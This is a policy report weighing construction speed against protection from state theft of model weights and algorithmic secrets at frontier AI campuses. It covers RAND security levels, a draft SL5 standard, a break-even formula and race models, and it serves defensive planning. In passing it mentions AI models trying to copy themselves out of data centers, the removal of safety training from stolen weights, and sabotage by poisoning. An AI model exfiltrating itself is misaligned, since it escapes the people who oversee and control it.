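# Construction speed and protection against state theft at frontier AI campuses

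## What could be stolen, what protection demands and why speed matters

Frontier developers are companies that train today's most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They train and run their models on campuses, sites where one or more data centers share power and networks. The largest planned campuses will each draw well over 1,000 megawatts. Epoch AI (2026), a research organization that tracks these sites, expects Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin to reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028 and the Anthropic-Amazon campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, to reach about 1,925 megawatts. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average.

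Foreign intelligence services have good reason to want what these campuses hold. Erich Grunewald and Asher Brass Gershovich of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, concluded in *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* that the sites now being built are not on track to withstand advanced state attackers. Better protection costs money and may slow construction, and rivals will use any delay. Developers and governments therefore have to decide whether protection against theft by a capable state justifies slower or more expensive construction.

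### Weights and algorithmic secrets

Model weights are the file of numbers that makes up a trained AI model. Engineers first choose the model's structure, called its architecture, and training then adjusts the numbers until the model performs well. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research organization RAND that set the terms for most later work, lists only two other things a thief would need to run the model: computing power and the architecture, which the thief might infer from the weights. The thief avoids the cost of the training run and the data, and can also strip out the safety training that the developer added before release.

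The size of the weights helps the defender. Frontier weights run to terabytes, so nobody can memorize them or pass them on in conversation. If a developer limits a building's outgoing link to one megabyte per second (an illustrative figure), sending out one terabyte takes about eleven and a half days. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed strongly about such limits. Some thought them an excellent defense that would barely disturb legitimate use, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive.

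Training, studying and running a model all require its weights and large numbers of AI chips, so developers keep the weights mostly in data centers. In the conference talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), co-lead of an industry group on state-level protection, said that some researchers still kept weights on laptops, a habit Thiergart expected to fade. A developer may also hold copies of one model at several campuses, including some used only to answer customers' queries. A thief needs just one copy, so heavily protecting one campus does little good if the same file is stored in an ordinary building elsewhere.

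Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods for training better models, and a thief can take them without copying any weights. Such a secret might be a new architecture, a better way of cleaning training data, or a technique for improving a model after its main training run. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a second RAND report, uses the slightly wider term "algorithmic insights", which also covers ways of running a finished model more cheaply. Among language models evaluated from 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance roughly every eight months. That rate measures the value of better methods in general and is little guide to what any one company is keeping secret.

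These secrets are kept in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. Some fill tens of thousands of lines of code, while others fit into a few sentences, which an employee can give away over dinner or by leaving a screen in view. Only the weights are closely tied to a campus. A researcher who knows the method may work in a San Francisco office and never visit the building where the chips are, so shielding that building doesn't prevent such leaks. Protecting the weights helps keep the methods secret only slightly, because stolen weights can reveal some of the methods used to make them.

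Stolen weights give the thief one working model immediately. A stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, provided the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it. A leading rival has these, but a small state mostly lacks them. A rival can also copy part of a model's ability without stealing its weights, by training its own model on the other model's answers, a practice called distillation.

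A country or company hopes these measures will protect its lead, meaning the number of months a rival would need to match its current capability.

### Five levels of protection

RAND grades security from SL1 to SL5 by the attacker it should stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. The right-hand column describes the effort an attacker puts into a single operation.

| Level | Attacker it is meant to stop | Scale of the operation |
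|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited skill, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers after easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with less money but real access |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state services | 100 specialists, one year, up to $10 million, with state backing |
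| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion, with state access built up over decades |

"State-level security" means roughly SL4 and SL5. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each mount operations of the kind in the SL4 row more than 100 times a year. It defines SL1 to SL4 by what a system can "likely" thwart, but SL5 requires only a plausible claim that the system would stop most of the operations in question. In 2024, RAND judged that nobody could yet build an SL5 system.

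Strong defenses in one area do not make up for weak ones in another. A developer with excellent software security can still lose its weights to a bribed technician or a doctored cable, so protection at these levels also covers the building, the staff and purchasing.

### What state-level security adds to a campus

*SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) of the SL5 Task Force, is the fullest public specification. The task force is a nonprofit group that works with security staff from frontier developers. The draft borrows heavily from US rules for rooms that hold the most sensitive intelligence. Together, its measures and RAND's fall into four kinds.

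- Site and building construction: builders enclose the protected rooms in unbroken walls, floors and ceilings, leave out windows, add shielding against stray radio signals, and put interlocking double doors at every entrance.
- Control of people and equipment: only specially vetted staff may enter without an escort, two of them must be present at all times, and guards keep unauthorized devices out.
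- Network isolation: operators cut the network that handles the weights off from the internet and keep the weights themselves in a smaller enclave within one facility, whose outgoing link is too narrow to carry the file away.
- Vetted supply chains: buyers check the makers of chips, software and building equipment, and inspect parts for tampering before anyone installs them.

Much of this protection also hinders sabotage, and Thiergart and colleagues expect it to help against AI models that try to copy themselves out of the building. A full account of the benefits would include both.

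Anyone who starts construction today is building to an unfinished specification. The SL5 draft is version 0.1. The US standards agency NIST is also at an early stage, with an initial public draft on AI data center security that the law firm Wiley described in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026).

### Why developers build fast

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX together plan up to $828 billion of capital spending in 2026, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). A large part of that is for data centers and the chips inside them. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the biggest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years.

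The industry measures speed by time to power, the time from a project's approval until its chips are running. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), modeled the finances of data centers in ten countries and found that delay hurt returns more than any other outside factor it tested, including electricity prices. A delayed data center has no computing to sell, so the money already invested in it earns nothing while interest on any loans accumulates.

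Delay also slows a frontier developer's own research, which depends on the campus. Getting more computing power sooner means having a stronger model sooner, which brings in customers and revenue and gives the developer's researchers better tools for building the next one. If that feedback loop is as strong as Phillips-Robins and colleagues think, a few months lost early could grow into a larger gap later. Commercial data center landlords can treat delay as a financial matter, but frontier developers see it as a threat to their competitive position, which makes them hard to persuade with arguments about cost alone.

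### Four different choices

People who argue about trading speed for security often mean different trades. There are at least four, and evidence about one can be quite misleading about another.

Security work can add cost without delaying a campus's opening if the developer plans for it from the start and it fits within a wait that would happen anyway. For example, if a site needs 24 months to get its power connection and shielding the rooms takes 12, the shielding raises the cost but doesn't delay the opening.

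A developer can accept a later opening, and has to if it insists on a security item that takes longer than everything else and can't be sped up by spending more. AI chips may be one such item. Thiergart and colleagues want chips that protect the weights even from someone with physical access to the hardware, but they note that commercial chips do not yet meet this standard and that such features take years to develop.

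A developer can build now and retrofit the protection once the campus is running. This keeps the opening date and defers the expense, but IAPS warns that building security in from the outset is simpler and cheaper, and that some features can't be added later. Thiergart and colleagues say that the items with long lead times "cannot be retrofitted on short notice". They propose that developers prepare those items years ahead, so that they could switch on full SL5 protection within six months of deciding to. Retrofitting also can't undo a theft, so protection added in 2029 would not help if a foreign service had copied the weights in 2028.

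Finally, a developer can open a campus on time but protect it with rules that slow the research done there. Under the SL5 draft, researchers could not write and run code interactively in the enclave that holds the weights; all code would have to pass testing and be cryptographically signed before it ran there. Large transfers between enclaves would travel on encrypted physical media, which the draft acknowledges may rule out training one model across several campuses. Thiergart said in 2025 that splitting up information as strictly as US government programs do would reduce AI companies' productivity prohibitively. The burden is probably heavier for a company that also wants to protect its algorithmic secrets because, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out, rules for protecting those secrets have to cover people and conversations, while rules for weights can focus on one central file.

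Running a finished model is easier to secure than developing the next one. The design in RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* uses proven technology that builders could install today, but it requires fixed software, limited connectivity and restricted access. Those limits would be workable for an emergency service but not for a research team that rewrites its software every day.

A developer can also reverse some of these choices more easily than others. Management can relax a code review rule in an afternoon if competition intensifies, or impose one if a threat appears, but walls and chips stay as they are for years. This is a reason to spend early on construction, even for someone who doubts that the strictest working rules will ever be worthwhile.

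### One company's interest and a country's

Companies and countries weigh these choices differently. Suppose two American developers are level with each other and nine months ahead of the best foreign rival. One of them opens its next campus three months late for the sake of security and falls three months behind the other. This may be a disaster for that company, but it changes very little for the United States, because the other developer still holds the nine-month lead.

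If a foreign service steals a company's model weights, the company loses valuable property but may well keep its customers. Much of the damage falls on its country's security and on competitors who had no say in how it guarded its buildings. IAPS expects private firms to underinvest in security for this reason. A company deciding alone therefore bears all the losses from its own delay but gets only part of the benefit of preventing a theft.

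Requiring more security could reduce a country's lead. If nothing else changed, a rule that delayed both developers by three months would cut the national lead from nine months to six, even if no one ever attempted a theft. Governments also have their own reasons to want speed. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that the countries that host these campuses will shape how AI develops and who controls it. However, they want democracies to improve their position relative to authoritarian rivals, and they say explicitly that this does not require a faster buildout overall. By that standard, a three-month delay is worth accepting only if the added protection prevents the country from losing more than three months of its lead to theft.

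## Arguments and models: does protecting the weights preserve a lead?

The best-known case for giving up some speed to gain security is *Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 essay series by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The case consists of several separate claims, and a reader can accept some and reject others.

### The case for accepting friction

Aschenbrenner argues that a rival who steals the weights gets, for the price of a spying operation, what took the developer chips, staff and years of work to produce. The rival catches up on the day of the theft, so the money the developer spent on getting there first buys no lead.

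He thought that stealing a 2024 model such as OpenAI's GPT-4 would have done little for China without the methods behind it. He worried about a later model that could do AI research by itself. A country that stole such a model could use it to build better ones, and he thought any American lead would then vanish, even if that country had been far behind. He thought algorithmic secrets needed protection sooner, since developers were already working out the methods for those later models. He estimated that such secrets were worth as much as having 10 to 100 times more computing power, whereas US export controls on chips raised Chinese developers' computing costs perhaps threefold. He predicted that key methods would leak to China within 12 to 24 months, a period that ended in June 2026.

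Some people in the industry objected that strict security rules would slow American developers too much. Aschenbrenner answers that if security slowed every American developer by 10%, the country would still keep the lead it built by doing research at 90% of full speed. Without security, he argues, it would keep no lead, because rivals would steal everything at once.

He calls the obstacle a tragedy of the commons. The country would gain if all the companies accepted the slowdown, but a company that accepts it alone loses ground to its American competitors and so has reason to refuse. Companies have since made this argument themselves. Suppose a foreign service has a 60% chance of stealing from each of two equally advanced developers, and its success at one doesn't affect its chances at the other. Its chance of getting at least one frontier model is then 84%. If one developer cuts its own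 risk to 20%, that chance falls only to 68%. If both do, it falls to 36%. The first company to invest therefore bears the full delay but reduces the country's risk fairly little until the second one follows.

The last claim is that security slows a developer more when it is added late. Aschenbrenner expects the US government to order a crackdown eventually, perhaps only when AI is about to overtake people at nearly everything. A developer starting from nothing at that point would lose much more time than one that had tightened its security in stages. Because the necessary hardware and campus designs take years to prepare, a country that hadn't begun would have to either continue with weights that others could steal or pause until the protection was ready. This is a good reason to start early, but it depends on the crackdown, since a developer that puts off security may avoid the slowdown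 altogether if the government never orders one.

Aschenbrenner's historical example comes from early nuclear research. In 1940 the physicist Enrico Fermi measured how graphite absorbs neutrons and, after much pressure from his colleague Leo Szilard, kept the result secret. In Germany, Walther Bothe got the same measurement wrong in 1941 and had no published figure to check it against. The German project turned to heavy water instead of graphite, a wrong path that Aschenbrenner thinks doomed it. Keeping a single result secret can therefore matter a great deal, but withholding a paper presumably delayed the American project very little, so the case is weak evidence on whether a secret is worth a delay. The secret was also a research finding, which resembles an algorithmic secret much more than a file of weights.

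Some recent papers still claim that stealing a model's weights wipes out its developer's lead. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), an agenda based on the views of more than 20 experts, says that adversaries who stole weights "could erase potentially years of technological advantage". *CloakLM* (2026), a technical paper on hiding weights in the memory of AI chips, states that theft eliminates the original provider's competitive advantage "entirely". Both make the claim in passing, without a calculation. *AI Security Priorities* discloses that Gekker and two coauthors work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI developers.

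### Three objections

Some people argue that a country can win despite leaks if it builds faster than the thief. Aschenbrenner replies that China may be able to build more than the United States, because a 100-gigawatt campus would be much easier to build there. If its models were equally good, China might then win the race. He also thinks a narrow win would be dangerous. A country with a lead of one or two years could spend an extra six months making sure that a very powerful system was safe, but if the lead were only one or two months, both sides would rush.

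The reply about building speed is a reason both to prevent theft and to build quickly. If China can outbuild the United States, American developers depend more heavily on better models and methods, so theft does them more harm. Delays in opening their own campuses also do them more harm.

A more awkward objection is that the security might fail anyway, in which case the delay would achieve nothing. Aschenbrenner quotes a security expert who thought that China could probably still steal the weights if it made the theft its top priority, even after an all-out private effort to protect them. The expert thought only something like a government project would bring the probability down to single digits. Aschenbrenner replies that China's services were not yet making that kind of effort in 2024, so American security only had to stay ahead of what they were actually doing. He also points out that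 some trading firms keep secrets that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation, and he guesses that only dozens of people at a developer need to know the key details of any one method. This seems a fair answer for the short term, but it is less reassuring for a campus that takes two years to build and then runs for many more, because its security has to withstand the effort that foreign services will make later.

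Rivals also advance without stealing anything. They do their own research, hire staff, read what others publish and distill the models they can query. Aschenbrenner's case that a lead can survive this relies on secrecy about methods. He expected developers to run out of useful training text, and thought rivals without new methods for getting past that limit would be stuck. Leading developers had stopped publishing such methods, so he expected their lead to grow. If he is right, that is mainly a reason to guard offices and conversations, and it does little to justify delaying a campus's construction.

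### A break-even rule

These disagreements are largely about quantities. The rule that follows is this report's own illustration and does not come from any of the works cited. It needs five numbers:

- L, the lead in months;
- d, the number of months by which protection sets the leader back;
- k, the share of the lead lost to theft, from 0 to 1;
- p₀, the probability of theft without protection;
- p₁, the probability of theft with protection.

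Without protection, the leader can expect to keep L × (1 − p₀k) months of its lead. With protection it starts from a shorter lead, L − d, and can expect to keep (L − d) × (1 − p₁k). Protection pays if the second figure is larger, which means that

d < L × k × (p₀ − p₁) / (1 − p₁k).

Suppose a leader is 8 months ahead, a theft would destroy 80% of that lead, and protection cuts the probability of theft from 0.6 to 0.2. The leader can expect to keep about 4.2 months of its lead without protection, and about 6.7 months with protection that causes no delay. If protection delays the leader by about 3.0 months, the expected lead is the same with or without it.

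| Case | L | k | p₀ | p₁ | Longest delay worth accepting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 8 months | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3.0 months |
| Theft costs less of the lead | 8 months | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.0 month |
| Shorter lead | 3 months | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.1 months |
| Protection mostly fails | 8 months | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 months |
| Aschenbrenner's comparison | 8 months | 1 | 1 | 0 | 8.0 months |

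The last row shows why the choice between 90% and nothing looks so easy. Aschenbrenner assumes that without protection theft is certain and takes everything, and that protection always works. On those assumptions, any delay shorter than the whole lead is worth accepting. With more moderate assumptions, his conclusion can still hold, but only for delays of a few months or a few weeks. How much delay is worth accepting therefore depends heavily on the real values of L and k, which have to be measured.

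His example also concerns a continuing slowdown of research, whereas a late campus is a one-off delay. A 10% slowdown loses 1.2 months of progress per year, which would use up the 3.0 months of the starting example in two and a half years and the 1.1 months of the shorter lead in less than one. A modest but continuing slowdown can therefore set research back more than a campus that opens a few months late.

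The rule counts every month of lead as equally valuable, which is doubtful. If each halving of the lead is equally bad (going from eight months to four is as bad as going from four to two), the limit in the starting example rises from 3.0 months to 3.8, because theft threatens to leave the leader with almost nothing. Suppose instead that a country needs a six-month lead to make a dangerous system safe, and that a shorter one is useless. A three-month delay then cuts the lead from eight months to five, which is certain to be too short, while an unprotected leader still has a 40% chance of keeping all eight. People who want a lead for the sake of safety therefore need to say how long it has to be.

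The rule also assumes that a month's delay shortens the lead by a month. That is probably too pessimistic for a whole country, since one late campus doesn't stop work at the others. The rule leaves out money, repeated thefts, any response by the rival, and any benefits of protection unrelated to a lead. It also treats the probability of theft as fixed, although a longer lead makes the weights a more tempting target.

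### When secrets leak steadily

Weights are stolen at a particular moment, while methods tend to leak gradually. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leader and a follower to find out how long an agreement to pause AI development could last. The same model helps in judging whether a fast builder can keep its lead despite leaks.

In the simplest version, the follower advances in two ways. Its own research moves at a constant speed, a. It also benefits from diffusion, meaning knowledge that reaches it from the leader, which closes a fixed fraction, δ, of the remaining gap each month. If the leader advances at speed v, the gap settles at

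(v − a) / δ.

In the model, a leader that moves faster than the follower's own research never loses its whole lead, however much it leaks, so the fast builder's argument is correct there. But halving the leaks doubles the lead, so secrecy can help as much as a large gain in speed.

The formula can also be used to compare speed with secrecy, though Gan doesn't do this. In the paper's main scenario, the follower's own research runs at about 13% of the leader's pace. A security program that slows the leader by 10% then widens the gap if it cuts leaks by more than about 12%. If the follower's own research ran at 60% of the leader's pace, the program would have to cut leaks by more than 25%. At 90%, the slowed leader would eventually have no lead, and no amount of secrecy would help. So the stronger a rival's own research is, the less a leader gains by giving up speed for secrecy.

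Diffusion also changes how much a delay reduces a country's safety margin. It weakens as the follower gets closer, because there is less left to learn from the leader. In Gan's scenario, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that stops completely. By that reasoning, a country that opens a campus three months late could lose rather less than three months of its margin.

Gan then halves the diffusion rate to represent better algorithmic security, and the catch-up time rises from 12 months to 14.9. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter, one of the paper's ways of representing chip restrictions, adds only 1.5 months. The 2.9-month gain from security is close to the 3.0-month limit in the starting example above, but this is a coincidence because the inputs are unrelated. Gan doesn't consider what the security would cost or whether anyone could achieve it. In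 the model, diffusion accounts for 81% of the follower's initial progress, a share that nobody has measured. It follows from the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time, which are judgments borrowed from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

In this model, a theft of weights would suddenly narrow the gap. If nothing else changed, the leader would pull away again and recover half of the lost ground in about six and a half months, which supports those who favor building fast. But if the stolen AI model can do research, the follower also speeds up, and the gap settles at a permanently lower level. Both sides of the argument can therefore be right, because a fast builder can recover from losing a model that mainly answers customers' questions but may not recover from losing one that automates AI research.

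### Race models and the value of a gap

Formal models of technology races mostly address whether competition makes developers careless about accidents. They are still relevant to theft because stealing changes the gap between rivals and what they know about each other.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents one of the simplest models, in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that hurts everybody. Enmity, e, measures how much teams hate losing, from 0, where a team doesn't mind who succeeds, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

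Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team gains by departing alone. They do so for three states of knowledge. With enmity at 1 and μ at 2, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

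More enmity between teams always makes disaster more likely, and more teams usually do. Surprisingly, knowledge of other teams' capabilities can also increase the risk. When all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level is its capability lead over the second team divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. The leader therefore takes fewer precautions when the second team is close behind than when it is far behind.

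Armstrong and colleagues' model gives some formal support to Aschenbrenner's worry about narrow leads. With enmity at 1, a leader with a gap of 0.8 chooses a safety level of 0.8 and runs a 20% risk of disaster. If a thief closes half of the gap and both sides know it, the leader lowers its safety level to 0.4 and the risk rises to 60%. But the model does not include theft or spending to prevent it. "Safety" in the model means taking care to avoid accidents, and a winner that skimps on it endangers itself. Much of the harm from skimping on security falls on others, so developers may be more tempted to skimp on security than on safety.

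In this model the highest score always wins, but real research is less predictable. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, so a higher score only improves the chance of winning. In its version for two states, the size of that improvement depends on how decisive the race is. Under its formula, a state with a score advantage of 0.5 wins 62% of the time if decisiveness is 1 and 95% of the time if it is 6. States take more risks in more decisive races, because giving up a little safety then greatly improves their chance of winning.

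Luck also changes the result about knowledge. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that open knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when the race is highly decisive. Otherwise, open knowledge tends to reduce the danger, because states that discover they are far apart compete less intensely. The researchers mention that capabilities could become openly known through spying that makes secrets impossible to keep. One of their examples is the supposed missile gap of the late 1950s, when the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles and the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 and learned that the Soviets had four. Better information might have prevented some of that race.

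A thief who copies the leader's weights learns how good the model is and also catches up with it. If the victim notices the theft, the two states move toward a situation in which the gap between them is small and both know it. Emery-Xu and colleagues consider this situation the most dangerous, and give the space race after Sputnik as an example. This is a reason to keep the weights secure but worry less about a rival knowing roughly what the model can do.

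*Safety Not Guaranteed* models when states deploy a technology before learning how to make it safe. In this model, however, a laggard that is only moderately hostile or not very capable holds back unless it catches up with the leader. Theft would be one way to catch up, so protecting the weights from such a laggard also reduces the shared danger. But Emery-Xu and colleagues summarize the paper as finding that a larger gap raises the risk when rivals are very hostile, so a country that sees its rival that way can't assume that a longer lead makes the world safer.

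More recent work treats restraint as something rivals might choose. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms decide from moment to moment how fast to advance, while knowledge of how to make AI safe improves at a steady rate. If the leading firm's capability gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. Only racing is stable when the risk is low, firms pace themselves out of self-interest when it is high, and either can happen in between. So the claim that a rival will press ahead whatever one does is true only under some conditions. In a related model, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms facing high risk want to stop if and only if their rivals stop. When they can't observe each other well, each waits for the other to give up first.

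Security can make such restraint harder. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms are less able to sustain a slower pace when new capabilities stay hidden for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before anyone reacts. Strict security hides a developer's weights from rivals, and presumably its progress too. Developers that want both security and mutual restraint would need a way to show their progress, for example to inspectors, without exposing the model itself.

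Successful protection might also make winning more attractive. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a two-country model, includes a "winner's advantage" that runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means the winner takes everything. It depends partly on how much of the winner's progress spills over to the loser. Theft is one such spillover, so a country that can keep its weights has more to gain from racing than one that expects them to be stolen.

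Rivals may speed up on very little information. In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, Ding (2026) models a developer that publishes a warning about a dangerous capability. The warning contains no technical details, but a competitor can infer that the developer has made progress and may make its next investment sooner. As a real example of a quick reaction, Ding cites OpenAI's account of starting work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics, within days of hearing rumors of a breakthrough elsewhere. A spy who steals no weights but reports that the leader has advanced could have a similar effect, and so might the sudden addition of thick walls and armed guards at a campus. However, Ding notes that the same news discourages a rival that thinks it can no longer catch up.

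There is a little evidence on how people behave in such races. In the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who fell behind tended toward unsafe development, and the best predictor of an unsafe move was that the opponent had just made one. This fits the idea that close races spread recklessness, although choices in a simplified game are weak evidence about governments. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws on role-playing exercises about the future of AI, in which theft of weights or algorithmic secrets was one of the most common events. Players who hadn't secured their systems often learned late in the game that their earlier successes might be worthless. Such games show that players find theft an obvious move, but they can't show how often it would work, because the rules and the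 people running the game determine whether it succeeds.

The race models support the view that a gap is worth having, at least between rivals who aren't bitter enemies. None of them includes a developer that can spend time to make theft less likely, so they don't show how many months of delay to accept.

### Reasons to protect weights without a lead

If the lead is zero, the break-even rule allows no delay at all. Several arguments for protection survive even then.

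Thiergart took up this case in the 2025 talk, arguing that security would still matter if China had caught up, because of the risk of sabotage. Once AI models do most of the work of AI research, each advance may speed up the next, and two rivals who are level at that point have much stronger reasons to damage each other's systems. Nobody knows how long a victim would need to recover, and an interruption of days or weeks could be enough to lose the race permanently. An attacker could also tamper with the training data or the model itself so that it performs slightly worse than it should, and the developer could waste months of computing power on it without noticing. Thiergart adds that stolen algorithmic secrets help saboteurs by showing them where an attack would do the most harm.

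This argument is strongest when rivals are close, because they then have the most to gain from interrupting each other. That is also when the argument from a lead is weakest. The argument is hard to quantify, and it justifies only measures that stop sabotage as well as copying. A low-bandwidth outgoing link keeps the weights in but does nothing about a cooling system that has been tampered with, whereas vetting staff and inspecting equipment help with both. Fudenberg and Koh also mention proposals to keep the United States and China cooperating through the threat of sabotaging each other's data centers. Supporters of such proposals would have mixed feelings about protecting campuses from sabotage, because it would weaken that threat.

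Misuse is another reason to protect the weights, because a thief can remove a model's safety training. Gekker and colleagues cite research in which relatively few additional training examples removed this training and left the model's abilities intact. They add that tricking a model through its prompts produces bad behavior only temporarily, whereas someone with a stolen copy can alter it permanently and pass it on. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that thieves would not face the legal, commercial and reputational pressures that push developers to release models safely. These dangers exist whoever leads the race, but stealing a model adds little to them if anyone can download an equally capable one. The argument therefore applies mainly to models that are clearly better than those with public weights.

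Finally, China isn't the only possible thief. Aschenbrenner names Russia, Iran and North Korea, and Thiergart makes the same point about other countries with strong cyber forces. A state that can't train a frontier model may be many years behind, so it would gain far more from a theft than a close competitor, as long as it had enough chips to run the model. The United States might be level with China and still have a long lead over these countries. Some of them are also easier to keep out than China's best services, so protection below SL5 could stop many of their attempts with less delay to construction. Aschenbrenner compares this with nuclear weapons, which the United States works hard to keep from hostile states even though its own arsenal would remain far larger.

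## Expert estimates of how much state-level security slows development

The break-even rule requires a value for d, the number of months protection sets a developer back. Security engineers have studied what state-level protection involves, and a few have roughly estimated how long parts of the work would take. The one-off delay from finishing a campus late and the continuing slowdown from strict working rules need separate estimates.

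### RAND's panel of 2024

RAND based *Securing AI Model Weights* mainly on interviews with 32 experts. Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security. Six were government national security staff, six came from the wider security industry, four were independent AI experts who had worked at frontier companies, and two specialized in insider threats.

RAND researchers listed 38 ways to steal weights, from cracking passwords to a military takeover of the building. They asked experts to rate, from 1 to 5, how feasible each attack was for each of five classes of attacker, then showed them the draft scores and held workshops to debate them. Most experts commented on only a minority of the attacks, so the final scores are RAND's estimate of the central opinion rather than true averages. RAND then assigned each security measure to the lowest security level whose attackers could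 carry out the attack it blocks. Eight of the 38 attacks were probably beyond criminals and insiders but within reach of states.

This method reveals a lot about what attackers can do but rather little about how long defenders need. RAND gave no estimate in months, but said that some SL5 measures may take years to put in place and that SL4 requires much larger sacrifices of productivity and convenience than the levels below it. It found that nobody could yet reach SL5, because developers lacked hardware that would let them serve customers from a model protected to that level and would probably need help from national security agencies to carry out the full list of measures.

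The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed fundamentally about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would already keep out every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Delaying a campus to get beyond SL3 makes sense only if the truth lies between these views, because the extra protection is unnecessary if the first group is right and barely changes the probability of theft if the second group is right.

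The specialists also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. RAND suggests a compromise: software that lets staff use the weights without being able to copy them. In general, the specialists disagreed most about the measures that would reduce productivity most, both about how much they would help and how much they would slow work. In 2024, the specialists therefore had no shared estimate of the slowdown.

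In August 2026 RAND partly updated its 2024 finding about SL5 with a design for sites that only run finished models. The design relies on proven parts such as data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction. A year earlier, Thiergart had listed as an open question whether anyone could keep running models for users at SL5. RAND recommends detailed design and prototyping next, so its confidence comes from the maturity of the components, not from experience with a working site. The 2024 finding may still hold for campuses where researchers develop new models.

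### What has to start years ahead

The SL5 Task Force spent about nine months on workshops and research before publishing its draft standard, with a technical group of about 100 people from frontier developers, government and data center companies. Thiergart and colleagues wrote the standard mainly for a developer whose models are close to doing AI research on their own. They want developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, but they note that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028, so the protection could arrive after the models that most need it.

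Besides weights, the draft protects research and software that would help a rival build a comparable model, the data that goes into a model (which a saboteur could poison) and its answers (which a rival could use for distillation). This wide scope greatly affects how many people have to work under the strictest rules.

The first version concentrates on measures with long lead times, and the reasons for the long lead differ from one to the next.

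Chips are probably the hardest case. A chip maker has to build in the security features before tapeout, when it sends the finished design to the factory. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, rely on the host computer's processor for part of their protection. A developer that wants better protection has to persuade the maker while it is still designing the chip. Thiergart and colleagues mention that the developer could instead let the chips run only bundles of operations that engineers have already checked for leaks. That removes the wait for a new chip but makes the developer's own engineering harder.

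A protected room needs unbroken walls, shielding, soundproofing, sealed openings for every cable, pipe and air duct, and its own power conditioning to prevent anyone from inferring what the computers are doing from the power line. Security also affects the choice of site and the building's layout, which a developer settles before construction starts.

Staff vetting takes time because a company has to set up an organization to do it. The draft sorts jobs into five sensitivity levels, uses a long disclosure form modeled on the US government's, and repeats the checks every 13 to 18 months. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private checks are good enough against a leading state, and say that developers may need government involvement. Suppliers are a separate problem, because someone who tampers with a chip during manufacture can bypass every other defense, and later work on the building can't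 fix that.

The draft leaves open several questions that would greatly change the construction bill, including whether the enclave holding the weights needs its own rack, room or building, and how strong the shielding around the racks has to be. Which US rules for secret facilities apply depends on whether the developer is worried only about stolen weights and encryption keys or also about sabotage and stolen methods. Shielding a row of racks would delay construction by a very different amount than putting up a separate building, so nobody can reliably estimate the delay from version 0.1.

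### Retrofitting a finished campus

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) makes the most detailed argument against adding the protection later. The Harris brothers run Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government. They interviewed more than 100 specialists over a year and toured a working AI data center with former special forces soldiers and intelligence professionals. Most of their sources are anonymous and long passages of the public version are blacked out, so outsiders can't check much of the evidence.

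They conclude that owners probably can't bring a finished data center up to SL5. Defenses against stray signals depend on the distance between air ducts and sensitive equipment, on shielding, and on controlled zones around the rooms, all of which designers have to plan for before construction starts. When they wrote in April 2025, designs for the 2026 chips were already being finalized. Many electrical and cooling parts come from China, and moving their production to the United States or its allies would take years. An owner who discovers the problem late can't quickly replace the site either, because a new data center can take well over a year to build.

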